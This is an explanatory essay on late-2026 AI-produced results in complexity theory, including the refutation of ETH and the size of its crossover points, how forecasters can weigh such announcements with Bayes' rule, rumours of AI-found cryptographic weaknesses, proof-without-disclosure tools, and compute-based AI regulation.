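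Researchers have known both of these steps for decades. They do not refute ETH by themselves, because the remaining formulas may still take exponential time. The new saving must therefore come from the other two ingredients.

**Rational interpolation** reconstructs a ratio of two polynomials from a few of its values. Suppose f(x) = (x + a)/(x + b) for unknown a and b, and f(0) is hard to calculate but f(1) = 3 and f(3) = 2 are easy. The two easy values give the equations 1 + a = 3 + 3b and 3 + a = 6 + 2b. Their solution is a = 5 and b = 1, so f(0) = 5. If a formula's number of solutions is the value of such a function at a hard point, an algorithm can evaluate the function at easier points and use those values to calculate the number of solutions.

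**Spectral replacement** presumably supplies those easier points. "Spectral" refers to eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain vectors. In older work on counting problems, researchers wrote each constraint as a small matrix and replaced it with another whose eigenvalues were different but related. They then counted solutions for several replacements and interpolated to recover the count for the original. Anthropic's paper seems to be at least as algebraic, since its bibliography includes works on tensors (higher-dimensional relatives of matrices) and on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system.

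Kintali's theorem states that for every fixed ε > 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in at most

C_ε × (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) × 2^(εn)

bit operations, where the constants C_ε and c_ε depend on ε. This is enough to refute ETH. It is no guide to practice without the size of the constants. Take ε = 0.1 and ignore the polynomial factor. The new algorithm then beats the old bound of 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n), when n is greater than log₂ C_ε divided by 0.286. If C_ε were 2^1000, this would happen at about 3,500 variables, where both algorithms would need some 2^1350 steps. A budget of 10^18 steps is about 2^60, so an algorithm whose constant is larger than 2^60 can't finish within it on any formula.

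### The bound in numbers

The papers' bound also has a hidden constant. To illustrate roughly how the running time grows, the table shows the exponent as a multiple of n, with the constant set to 1, logarithms taken to base 2 and the polynomial factor ignored. The true constant may be far larger. On this scale, brute force is 1 and the old PPSZ bound is 0.386.

| Number of variables | Exponent divided by n |
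|---|---|
| 65,536 | 1.00 |
| 1 million | 0.97 |
| 1 billion | 0.90 |
| 2^100 | 0.66 |
| 10^80 (roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe) | 0.49 |
| 2^560 | 0.386 |

Even with this generous constant, the exponent is never below n from 16 to 65,536 variables, so the bound is no better than brute force in that range. At a million variables, the bound is about 2^(0.97n). It drops below 1.307^n only above roughly 2^560 variables, or about 4 × 10^168.

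With the constant again set to 1, the extra factor of log log n in OpenAI's Lean proof raises the point where the bound beats 1.307^n from 2^560 to about 2^(1.1 million) variables. Theorists can reasonably ignore the difference, because either bound refutes ETH. It matters for running times, though, and shows that a crossover size can be very sensitive to details that the theorem doesn't depend on.

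### Where the algorithm stops being brute force

Szeider, who works at TU Wien, used the parameter choices and tests in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search, rather than guessing the constant. The main text's algorithm tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. The version in Appendix D, which achieves the bound in the main theorem, does so on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Szeider also published a short program that reproduces both thresholds in exact arithmetic.

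A faithful implementation would therefore try all 2^150 assignments of a formula with 150 variables, without ever running the new part of the algorithm. The search would take about 5 × 10^27 times as many steps as 1.307^150, making it too slow to be useful.

These thresholds are lower limits on the crossover size. Below them the algorithm cannot beat brute force, let alone PPSZ, and just above them it may still not be faster. Other published figures for Anthropic's algorithm include one from Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, and one from Majdoddin's paper on lowering the crossover.

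| Source | Algorithm | Number of variables | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szeider | OpenAI, main text | 2^(10^10) | Exhaustive search below this size |
| Szeider | OpenAI, Appendix D | 2^131071 | Exhaustive search below this size |
| Voss | Anthropic | 10^10000, or about 2^33,000 | Faster than brute force above this size |
| Majdoddin | Anthropic, with improvements | About 2^(8.6 billion) | Crossover for general 3-SAT |

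The two figures for Anthropic's algorithm are hard to reconcile, since Majdoddin's is much larger even after improvements. They may refer to different versions of the algorithm or to different competing algorithms. Majdoddin's figure is more reliable because it comes from a paper devoted to the calculation, while the other comes from a news summary. The disagreement makes no practical difference, because even the smallest number in the table has about 10,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

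### Lower bounds that lose their support

The refutation has had its largest effect on theory. Anthropic counts more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Most theorems that rely on such assumptions have the form "if ETH is true, then problem X has no algorithm faster than this". These theorems remain valid, but because ETH is false, they no longer give any information about problem X. Their conclusions may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes.

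| Conclusion | Assumption | Status after the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the largest clique among n nodes takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | ETH | False |
| Finding a clique of k nodes takes roughly n^k steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent | ETH | Unsupported |
| Orthogonal vectors cannot be solved in n^(2−ε) steps | SETH | Unsupported |
| Edit distance cannot be computed in n^(2−ε) steps | SETH | Unsupported |

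The first conclusion is false because the clique problem translates into SAT with little growth. A clique is a group of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other. The formula has one variable for each node, which is true if the node belongs to the clique, and one clause for each unlinked pair, which forbids choosing both. Counting the chosen nodes requires extra variables only in proportion to n. The subexponential algorithm for k-SAT therefore gives a subexponential algorithm for finding the largest clique. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane had shown that several other problems are related to 3-SAT in the same way, including colouring a map or network with a fixed number of colours.

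The other three conclusions concern problems that are already much easier than SAT. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide whether a set of n lists of zeros and ones contains two lists that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing all pairs takes about n² steps. Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one piece of text into another, and the textbook method also takes about n² steps for texts of length n. Backurs and Indyk showed in 2015 that a substantially faster method would give a faster SAT algorithm than SETH allows. Their proof translates SAT into edit distance, not the reverse, so the new SAT algorithm does not show how to compare two texts faster.

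### What has not become easier

P versus NP is still open, and the k-SAT algorithm doesn't give a faster way to solve the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum, because translating them into SAT adds too many variables. A common encoding of a tour has a variable for each pair of city and tour position, so 1,000 cities need a million variables. The illustrative bound is then about 2^967,000 steps, while the best direct algorithm for 1,000 cities takes roughly 2^1,000.

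One consequence does reach all of NP, but in a weak form. Bernardo Subercaseaux observed that the new algorithm speeds up the simulation of nondeterministic machines, which can guess correctly whenever they face a choice. An ordinary machine can simulate T steps of such a machine in time

2^O(T (log log T)³ / √log T)

Trying every sequence of guesses takes time exponential in T. If the hidden constant is 1, the new simulation is faster than 2^T only when T exceeds about 2^(600 million). T counts all the steps needed to check a solution, not just the guesses. Checking a tour of n cities requires looking up distances in a table with about n² entries, so the simulation is no faster than 2^n for the travelling salesman problem.

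Ciphers are safe from this algorithm for a similar reason. An attacker could write the search for a 128-bit key as a SAT formula, but the formula would typically also need thousands of variables for the intermediate steps of the encryption. At that size, the illustrative bound is worse than trying every assignment to the variables, which is itself far slower than trying all 2^128 keys.

The refutation also doesn't affect programs like Kissat, because their speed on industrial formulas never depended on a worst-case bound, so a chip designer who used a SAT solver on 25 October had no reason to change it two days later.

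### Other algorithms of autumn 2026

ETH was one of several barriers that fell within two months. The results differ greatly in how close they are to use.

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about n log n steps for n measurements, and engineers use it in devices such as mobile phones and medical scanners. OpenAI's first improvement, in early October, was tiny. In late November the company proved that about n√(log n) operations are enough, and that no linear circuit (the standard type of method, which only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants) can do better. Andreas Maier discusses the result in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026).

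If each unit of work takes r times as long in the new method as in the old one, the new method is faster when √(log₂ n) is greater than r, that is, when n is greater than 2^(r²). For r = 5, the crossover is 2^25, or about 34 million measurements, which some scientific computations reach. For r = 10, it is 2^100, which none will reach. At a billion measurements, the new method can be at most about 5.5 times as fast, even if r is 1. Operation counts also leave out the time spent moving data in and out of memory, which often dominates large transforms. The result could be useful one day, but only if r turns out to be unusually small.

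**Integer multiplication** is further from use, because the best confirmed result saves almost nothing even on numbers a trillion bits long.

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ steps. The exponent of the best known algorithm had fallen to about 2.371 by 2024, and in autumn 2026 it fell to 9/4, or 2.25, a big step for a record that had been moving in the third or fourth decimal place. For matrices with a million rows and columns, however, lowering the exponent by 0.121 saves only a factor of about 5 (10^(6 × 0.121) ≈ 5.3). That will not make up for the enormous constant factors typical of such algorithms.

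3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) are less famous outside computer science, but many theorists regarded them as firm barriers. 3SUM asks whether a list of n integers contains three that add up to zero, and a clever method takes about n² steps. APSP asks for the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the standard method takes about n³ steps. Theorists conjectured that no algorithm could lower either exponent by any fixed amount. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) is largely a two-year-old draft defending these conjectures. It appeared after the results from OpenAI and Anthropic, with the comment "It's dated, but that's the point."

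According to the draft, people believed the conjectures because many researchers had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. The author found a further argument for P ≠ NP more convincing, which is that a fast algorithm for SAT would make every problem in NP easy. The 3SUM conjecture has no comparable support. Only some 15 to 20 problems are known to be equivalent to 3SUM, and a similar number to shortest paths, so a faster algorithm for either would have had far fewer surprising consequences.

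These equivalences run in both directions, unlike the one from SAT to edit distance, so a faster algorithm for 3SUM speeds up all the problems in its group. Such improvements are also closer to being useful at practical sizes than the one for 3-SAT, because computers can already run the old algorithms on large inputs. Ignoring constant factors, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9 would make the algorithm about 4 times faster on a list of a million numbers, and lowering it to 1.99 would save about 13% of the running time.

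### Results that prove limits

Some of the autumn's results rule out fast algorithms. They include the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the lower bound of about n√(log n) for the Fourier transform, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979.

The conjecture is easiest to understand through two functions of an n × n matrix, the determinant and the permanent. Both are sums of the same n! products of entries, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. The signs make it possible to simplify the matrix first, so calculating the determinant takes only about n³ steps. The best known method for calculating the permanent takes roughly 2^n steps. If VP ≠ VNP, no method built only from additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps.

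This doesn't settle P versus NP, because a SAT algorithm may do things other than arithmetic on its input, such as inspecting individual bits. It also doesn't conflict with the refutation of ETH, because the new running time is still far from polynomial.

Several of the new algorithms from autumn 2026 make no difference at any problem size people use, and several of the new theorems show that particular problems will stay hard. It would therefore be wrong to say that hard problems became easy that season.

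### Do impractical algorithms become practical?

A proven improvement sometimes becomes useful only later. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies n-digit numbers in about n log n log log n steps. It becomes faster than simpler methods only at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 digits, and few people in 1971 needed to multiply numbers that long. Computers then became faster, and mathematicians began to calculate π to millions and later trillions of digits. Today GMP, a widely used software library for large numbers, includes a version of the method.

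In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven removed the log log n factor from the running time of multiplication, reaching n log n. Their proof applies to numbers with at least 2^(1729^12) bits, where 1729^12 is about 7 × 10^38. Harvey hoped that further work might make the method practical for numbers with billions or trillions of digits. That has apparently not happened, and OpenAI's algorithms have since beaten its theoretical record.

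The Schönhage–Strassen method became useful because people's inputs grew past its crossover size. An algorithm can become useful this way only if the computation is still feasible at that size. Multiplying numbers with 100,000 digits takes a fraction of a second by either method. For 3-SAT, with a limit of 10^18 steps, the old algorithm becomes impractical in the worst case at around 155 variables. If a new algorithm's crossover is far above that, larger formulas won't make it useful. Its crossover has to come down to a size at which it can finish.

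The form of the exponent matters as well as the constants. The next table shows the largest number of variables that can be handled in 10^18 steps, again with all hidden constants set to 1 and polynomial factors left out.

| Exponent | Largest number of variables |
|---|---|
| n (brute force) | 60 |
| 0.386n (PPSZ) | 155 |
| n log log n / √log n (October 2026) | 56 |
| n / log n | 540 |
| √n | 3,600 |

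The last three exponents all give subexponential running times, but the one from October 2026 does worse than brute force here. Its hidden constant would have to be about 0.36 or less to match PPSZ at 155 variables. By contrast, an algorithm with an exponent of √n and small constants could solve every 3-SAT formula with 3,000 variables.

Simpler proofs may help with the constants, because they make it easier to see which steps are wasteful. The first expositions were not written to reduce the constants, and the thresholds in OpenAI's paper reflect choices made for a proof about unlimited sizes, not for a program. Majdoddin's work on Anthropic's algorithm shows that the crossover can be lowered. It is now at about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. To reach 155 variables, the exponent would have to fall from 8.6 billion to about 7.

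## How a forecaster should update on an announcement

Szeider needed only a day to show that the algorithm behind OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is exhaustive search at every input size a computer could handle, because the paper contained the necessary numbers. Such evidence usually takes months to arrive, but investors, officials and journalists have to form a view sooner. Rough probabilities are good enough for this if forecasters write them down and revise them as evidence comes in.

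### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio when new evidence arrives:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Suppose one in 101 claims of a certain kind is true, which gives odds of 1 to 100. An expert then reads the proof and finds no error. If this happens with 80% of true claims and 4% of false ones, the likelihood ratio is 20. The odds rise to 1 to 5, or a probability of about 17%. The expert's verdict is strong evidence, but the claim is still probably false.

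The starting odds that an announcement is real depend as much on the rate of false claims as on the rate of true ones. If a field makes one real jump every 50 years and produces two false announcements a year, the odds start at 1 to 100. With one false announcement every five years, they start at 1 to 10, although real jumps are no more common.

The same piece of evidence counts only once. If 20 newspapers report the same press release, the last 19 stories add almost no new evidence, because they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true.

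### Four conditions for practical importance

"This will matter in practice" is too vague to forecast. A more precise version is that within three years, someone outside the announcing organisation will use the new method to solve problems they already had at least ten times as fast. For this to happen, the claim has to be correct, the method has to be well ahead of the best baseline, it has to be useful at real sizes, and it has to work beyond the instances in the announcement. The probability of all four is

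P(correct) × P(ahead of the baseline, if correct) × P(useful at real sizes, if both hold) × P(valid on other instances, if all three hold)

Each factor is the probability that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do, and ignoring this can produce a large error. Suppose half of the companies that announce speedups are careful and meet each condition with probability 0.9, while the other half are careless and meet each with probability 0.3. The average chance of meeting any single condition is then 60%. Multiplying four factors of 0.6 gives 13%, but the share of companies that meet all four conditions is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, or 33%. A company whose claim is correct is probably careful, so its chance of meeting the second condition is 75% rather than 60%. If it keeps meeting the conditions, its chance rises to 84% for the third and 88% for the fourth.

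Meeting one condition can make another less likely to hold. Google's team designed its 2015 instances to defeat simulated annealing, which produced the 100-million-fold speedup but also made the result unlikely to carry over to ordinary problems. When an organisation chooses its own instances, a very large lead over the baseline should sometimes lower a forecaster's confidence that the result will carry over.

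A forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding conditions, since ten probabilities of 80% multiply to only 11%. One safeguard is to compare the result with the share of similar claims that led to widely used products.

### Three worked examples

The table applies the method to three imaginary announcements, using illustrative numbers. Brackets show low and high values for the most uncertain inputs. The last row gives one result from all the low values and another from all the high values.

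| Condition | Unknown author's preprint: P = NP | Company: 1,000-fold optimisation speedup | AI laboratory: machine-checked theorem about a faster algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.00001 (0.0000001–0.001) | 0.9 (0.8–0.95) | 0.99 |
| Ahead of the best baseline | 1 | 0.15 (0.05–0.4) | 0.95 |
| Useful at real sizes | 0.2 (0.05–0.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.02 (0.001–0.1) |
| Valid beyond the chosen instances | 1 | 0.4 (0.2–0.6) | 1 |
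| All four | 1 in 500,000 | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| Range | 1 in 200 million to 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% to 16% | 0.1% to 9% |

The computer scientist Gerhard Woeginger's list of claimed solutions to P versus NP had passed a hundred entries by 2016, and experts accepted none of them. A hundred failures alone would justify a probability of roughly 1% for the next claim. The table's figure is far lower because most experts think P does not equal NP and because an unknown author is less likely than a large research team to find a proof first. Even a correct proof that P = NP might have no practical use. Nicky Mouha, a former cryptographer at the US standards body NIST, told Basu and Sabin (*AI's assault on the impossible*, 2026) that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice.

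A complete formal proof would move this estimate most. Suppose half of all authors with a correct proof produce a file that Lean accepts, and one in 1,000 authors with a wrong proof does too, perhaps because of a misstated theorem or a bug. The likelihood ratio is 500, so an unreviewed Lean file raises the odds of correctness only to 1 in 200. If several kernels accept the proof and other people have read the statement and the axioms, perhaps one wrong claim in ten million would pass, which raises the ratio to five million and the odds to 50 to 1 in favour.

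Experts rejected Deolalikar's proof in about a week, but they already knew him as a serious researcher. They may never read an unknown author's preprint, so months of silence are almost no evidence either way. A forecaster can leave the estimate at 1 in 100,000 until a formal proof appears or the author's program solves a public challenge, such as factoring a published number that no one else has factored.

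The company's measurements are probably accurate, and raising that probability from 0.9 to 1 would lift the final estimate only from 2.7% to 3%. Raising the baseline figure from 0.15 to 0.4 would lift the estimate to 7.2%. The baseline figure is as low as 0.15 because most of the disputed speedups described earlier shrank or vanished against a stronger baseline, though disputed claims may be worse than average.

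The most useful evidence would be a customer's test on its own problems that compares the new method with a well-tuned solver and counts all the time from input to answer. Suppose such a test shows at least a tenfold speedup for 90% of claims that meet all four conditions and for 3% of the others. A success then raises the probability that a claim meets all four from 2.7% to 45%. A second success with an unrelated customer might multiply the odds by ten, which would bring the probability to 89%.

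Outside researchers answered both the neural-network claim about independent sets and Kipu Quantum's runtime claim within about a year, so a year is a reasonable time to wait for a test like this. The company could publish its instances much sooner. If 70% of companies with a real advantage and 30% of the others publish theirs within six months, then the company not publishing by then lowers the estimate to 1.2%.

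The machine check leaves almost no doubt that the laboratory's theorem is correct. The remaining doubt about the baseline is mostly whether the result is new, since in October 2025 OpenAI's model had only rediscovered published solutions to Erdős's problems. The practical forecast depends almost entirely on the probability that the new algorithm becomes useful at a practical input size, and doubling that probability doubles the forecast. A probability as low as 0.02 suits an exponential problem like 3-SAT, but it should be higher for a problem that computers can already solve on large inputs, such as shortest paths.

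An explicit crossover size would therefore change this estimate most, and specialists can often calculate one within days or weeks if the paper states its constants. If the crossover is as far beyond practical sizes as it was for 3-SAT, only a much better successor could make the approach useful in practice. That could take years, so checking once a year makes more sense than following every new bound.

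### Expert expectations as evidence

Bill Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. The share who thought P and NP differ was 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. In the 2019 poll, it was 99% among those he counted as experts.

These shares are not probabilities, since a poll would show 100% agreement if every expert were 70% sure that P ≠ NP. Respondents also chose whether to answer, and they had mostly read the same papers, so a hundred responses provide much less evidence than a hundred independent judgments would. Their confidence rested largely on decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms, and the refutation of ETH showed that such failures can mislead.

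The refutation should also have made P = NP somewhat more likely, because P = NP implies that ETH is false. Suppose that before October 2026 a forecaster gave P = NP a probability of 1% and thought ETH 90% likely if P ≠ NP. ETH could then be false either because P = NP (1%) or despite P ≠ NP (9.9%). Once ETH is known to be false, the probability of P = NP is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. The update is smaller for a forecaster who was less confident in ETH. With 70% instead of 90%, the probability rises only to about 3%.

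The proof of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, lowers the estimate instead. If it rules out half the scenarios in which P = NP, the estimate falls from 9% to about 5%.

Predictions with dates are easier to score. Computational Complexity gives Gasarch's own record on the Unique Games Conjecture:

- In 2006 he expected a proof by 2011, which was wrong.
- In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right.
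- In January 2026 he expected one by 2046. This was literally right, but he admits that he had a wait of 10 to 20 years in mind, and the proof came the same year.

Gasarch was right each time that the conjecture was provable, but he had little idea when someone would prove it. Three predictions about one problem can't show how well experts forecast in general, but other results from 2026 also surprised people who knew the field well. According to Basu and Sabin, OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck wrote of a result in November that he had never expected to see anything like it in his lifetime.

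Experts were sometimes wrong about the answer too. They were right about the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, but many underestimated algorithms by believing ETH and the conjectures that 3SUM and shortest paths have no substantially faster algorithms. They also overestimated how fast matrix multiplication could be. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2. He had doubted this because he saw no strong argument for it. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

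The strength of an expert's argument is better evidence than the expert's confidence. AI systems can now try far more approaches than people did, so people's past failures to solve a problem are weaker evidence that it is hard than they used to be. Forecasts of when a problem will be solved need especially wide ranges.

### Whether old failure rates apply to AI laboratories

A forecaster who judged OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 by the record of P versus NP manuscripts would have dismissed hundreds of correct theorems. In the first few days, OpenAI had to withdraw or repair only a small share of the papers, a far better record than that of lone claimants. By late November, Aaronson was assuming that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is "correct barring information to the contrary". A laboratory also has more to lose than an anonymous author, and its models can usually supply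 a formal proof.

Forecasters have several reasons for caution. The 722 papers came from one model and one company, so they share strengths and weaknesses and are not 722 independent tests. OpenAI also chose which results to release, and more errors may turn up in the unformalised proofs. The company's motive is unclear too. Gasarch could not identify a business model behind the work, and his proofreader suspected that the aim was to attract investors. Such motives can affect how a company describes a theorem's importance, though they cannot make a machine-checked theorem false.

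The old failure rates combine different kinds of failure, only some of which have become rarer. For a theorem with a reviewed formal proof, the historical rate of wrong proofs is now irrelevant, whoever the author is. For a laboratory's proof that lacks a reviewed formal version, an error rate of a few per cent seems a sensible guess. A laboratory's claim that its new solver is 1,000 times as fast deserves the same scepticism as any other company's, because checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that the speed comparison used a fair baseline. A correct theorem from a laboratory is no more likely to have small constants than one from a professor.

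### The rumours of November 2026

None of this helps much when a laboratory keeps its result secret. In late November 2026 a rumour spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers, which would undermine RSA encryption. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) links the rumour to Aaronson, who had cited multiple sources. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November.

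Six AI-generated papers from Google Research probably fed the rumour. Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, pointed out that they only proved the running time of the existing method, the number field sieve, without unproven assumptions, and contained no faster algorithm. People had mistaken one result for another, as they had with Khachiyan's theorem in 1979.

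On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" that the laboratories had important unpublished results in cryptography. He was much less confident about what they were, and worried that the details had been garbled in retelling. Two days later, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) added that he had specific information about one forthcoming theoretical result, which would not put any current system in imminent danger. He had only rumours about anything worse, but he took them seriously because earlier rumours about the laboratories' mathematics had proved right, and because it would be astonishing luck if the new AI mathematicians broke none of the current systems.

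On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Some of the new "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers, relies on these problems. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), Aaronson described the algorithm as apparently impractical even on a large quantum computer. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser agreed in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that an attack on today's systems would need astronomical resources.

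Two days later the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, urged a faster move to post-quantum encryption. Hale (2026) reports in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affect some systems in current use. These discoveries were separate from the lattice papers. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed this in a joint statement on 5 December, saying that each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They added that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

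By 6 December, the parts of the rumour had fared very differently:

| Part of the rumour | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The laboratories have unpublished results in cryptography | They confirmed it on 5 December |
| A theoretical result that endangers no current system will soon appear | Anthropic's lattice papers of 30 November fit this description |
| One of the laboratories can factor large numbers in polynomial time | Nobody has confirmed it |

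The rumour was right that something existed but unreliable about what it was. In *Cryptopocalypse*, Recht (2026) called the talk of broken encryption irresponsible on 1 December. His objection to the specific claims had some merit, but four days later the laboratories confirmed that they had found real weaknesses.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

Before the official announcements, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, noted that cryptography was conspicuously missing from the areas of mathematics in which the laboratories had published, and took this as a sign that they were withholding results. He also gave a reason for doubt, which was that an attack requires a new idea and can't be made just by proving a theorem that everyone already believes. This reason was weak by then, because the refutation of ETH had already gone against expert opinion and required a new algorithm.

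Silence is also hard to interpret because the government may have asked for it. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), summarising that report in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency made the request before the rumours began. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story with unnamed sources, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all complied, and that Anthropic's work has been on hold since October. The joint statement mentions no pause. If research stopped in October, a lack of publications in November reveals little about how much the companies had found.

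The published results don't indicate what has been withheld either. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported real advances that affected no system in use, and the lattice papers were similar. Laboratories publish harmless results and hold back dangerous ones, so the public record would look like this whatever they had withheld.

How the laboratories treat their own systems is more informative. In the joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic promise to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. This is expensive, and would be hard to explain if the weaknesses had no practical importance. But since the laboratories plan to take months, they presumably don't expect attacks within days.

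The next table gives illustrative numbers for this argument. The likelihood is the chance that the laboratories would both deny an immediate threat and speed up their own migration this much.

| Possibility | Probability before | Likelihood | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses will never matter in practice | 50% | 0.1 | 19% |
| They could lead to a usable break within several years | 40% | 0.5 | 77% |
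| Someone already has a usable break | 10% | 0.1 | 4% |

The last row depends on how much one trusts the denial. The laboratories consulted the government closely about what to disclose, and they might have written the same statement if a break already existed. Increasing the likelihood in that row to 0.5 would raise the final probability from 4% to 17%.

Other reports fit the middle possibility. According to VandeHei, the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as more reassuring than that, but notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said how badly the findings weaken them.

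It also helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker, set out four levels:

- low, if there is only a rumour
- mixed, if there is a published method or a laboratory's statement that nobody has checked
- credible, after a check by outside cryptographers or a repeatable demonstration on a non-trivial key
- confirmed, if others can repeat a break of real-size keys

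On 28 November the tracker rated the RSA claim "low". The joint statement doesn't name RSA, so it gives little reason to raise that rating.

Even a confirmed break of RSA would be weak evidence about scheduling or routing, because factoring is probably not NP-complete.

### Proof without disclosure

A laboratory could make its claims easier to judge without revealing its methods. The simplest tool is a hash commitment. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly work out the text from the fingerprint. The laboratory publishes the fingerprint now and the text later, and anyone can check that the two match.

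The entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, whom Aaronson lists among the many people briefed on the lattice result, published a hash of the title of Anthropic's paper. Michael DeBono then used AI models to guess plausible titles until one produced the same hash. A computer that tests a billion hashes per second could check a billion plausible titles in one second. Adding a secret string of 128 random bits to the title before hashing it would have prevented DeBono from confirming his guess, because there are about 3 × 10^38 such strings, too many to test.

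A commitment proves only that someone had a text on a certain date. The text could still be wrong, and a dishonest company could commit to many contradictory claims and later reveal only the one that came true. If laboratories registered all their withheld results this way and eventually published them, forecasters would finally have a record from which to calculate how often such claims are correct.

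A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing others that a precise statement is true while revealing nothing else. In March 2026 Google used one to support its estimate of the quantum computer needed to break a widely used type of encryption. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that outsiders could verify the estimate without seeing the circuits behind it.

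A zero-knowledge proof, like a Lean proof, is only as reliable as the program that checks it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm exploited software bugs to produce a valid-looking proof of a better result than Google's, which the firm did not have. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected.

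Craig Gidney, one of the paper's co-authors, writes that the team had not expected the secret to last the year. According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026), others reproduced and improved the circuits within two months. Once rivals have proof that a solution exists, they know the search is worthwhile.

A demonstration is enough for some claims. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is very easy to verify, whereas a subtle speedup may need a formal proof and experts to check the statement being proved. A laboratory that claimed to factor large numbers quickly could factor several chosen by outsiders, and anyone could check the answers by multiplication. A demonstration would not work for a break that is only plausible with far more computing power, which is how VandeHei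 describes the current findings.

The remaining option is for trusted reviewers to read the secret result and publicly answer a fixed list of questions: whether it affects a standard in current use, how much computation an attack would need at the recommended key size, and whether anyone has tested it. Reviewers should have no financial stake, or at least declare one. Goldwasser, for instance, discloses in her article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. According to the Reuters report, the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at any significant findings, which might leave fewer reviewers free to speak.

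Suppose a reviewer reports that there is no usable break. If reviewers would report this in 90% of cases where there is no usable break and in 9% of cases where there is one, the report divides the odds of a break by ten, and a probability of 17% falls to 2%. A second report from a reviewer chosen by the same laboratory would lower the odds by less, because whatever misled the first reviewer could easily mislead the second.

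## What AI rules based on computing power assume about algorithms

Several AI laws set a fixed threshold for a model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Other rules restrict the chips that perform those operations. Both kinds of rule assume that a given amount of computing power produces roughly the same capability from one year to the next. A sudden algorithmic improvement would make that assumption false, and a legislature would need months or years to revise the law.

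### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Transparency duties, heavier for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar duties |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits of large developers |
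| US remote-access rule, since 19 November 2026 | More than 12,000,000 units of chip performance | Export licence |

Under the EU Act, a developer whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, and the Act mentions algorithmic improvements as a reason to do so.

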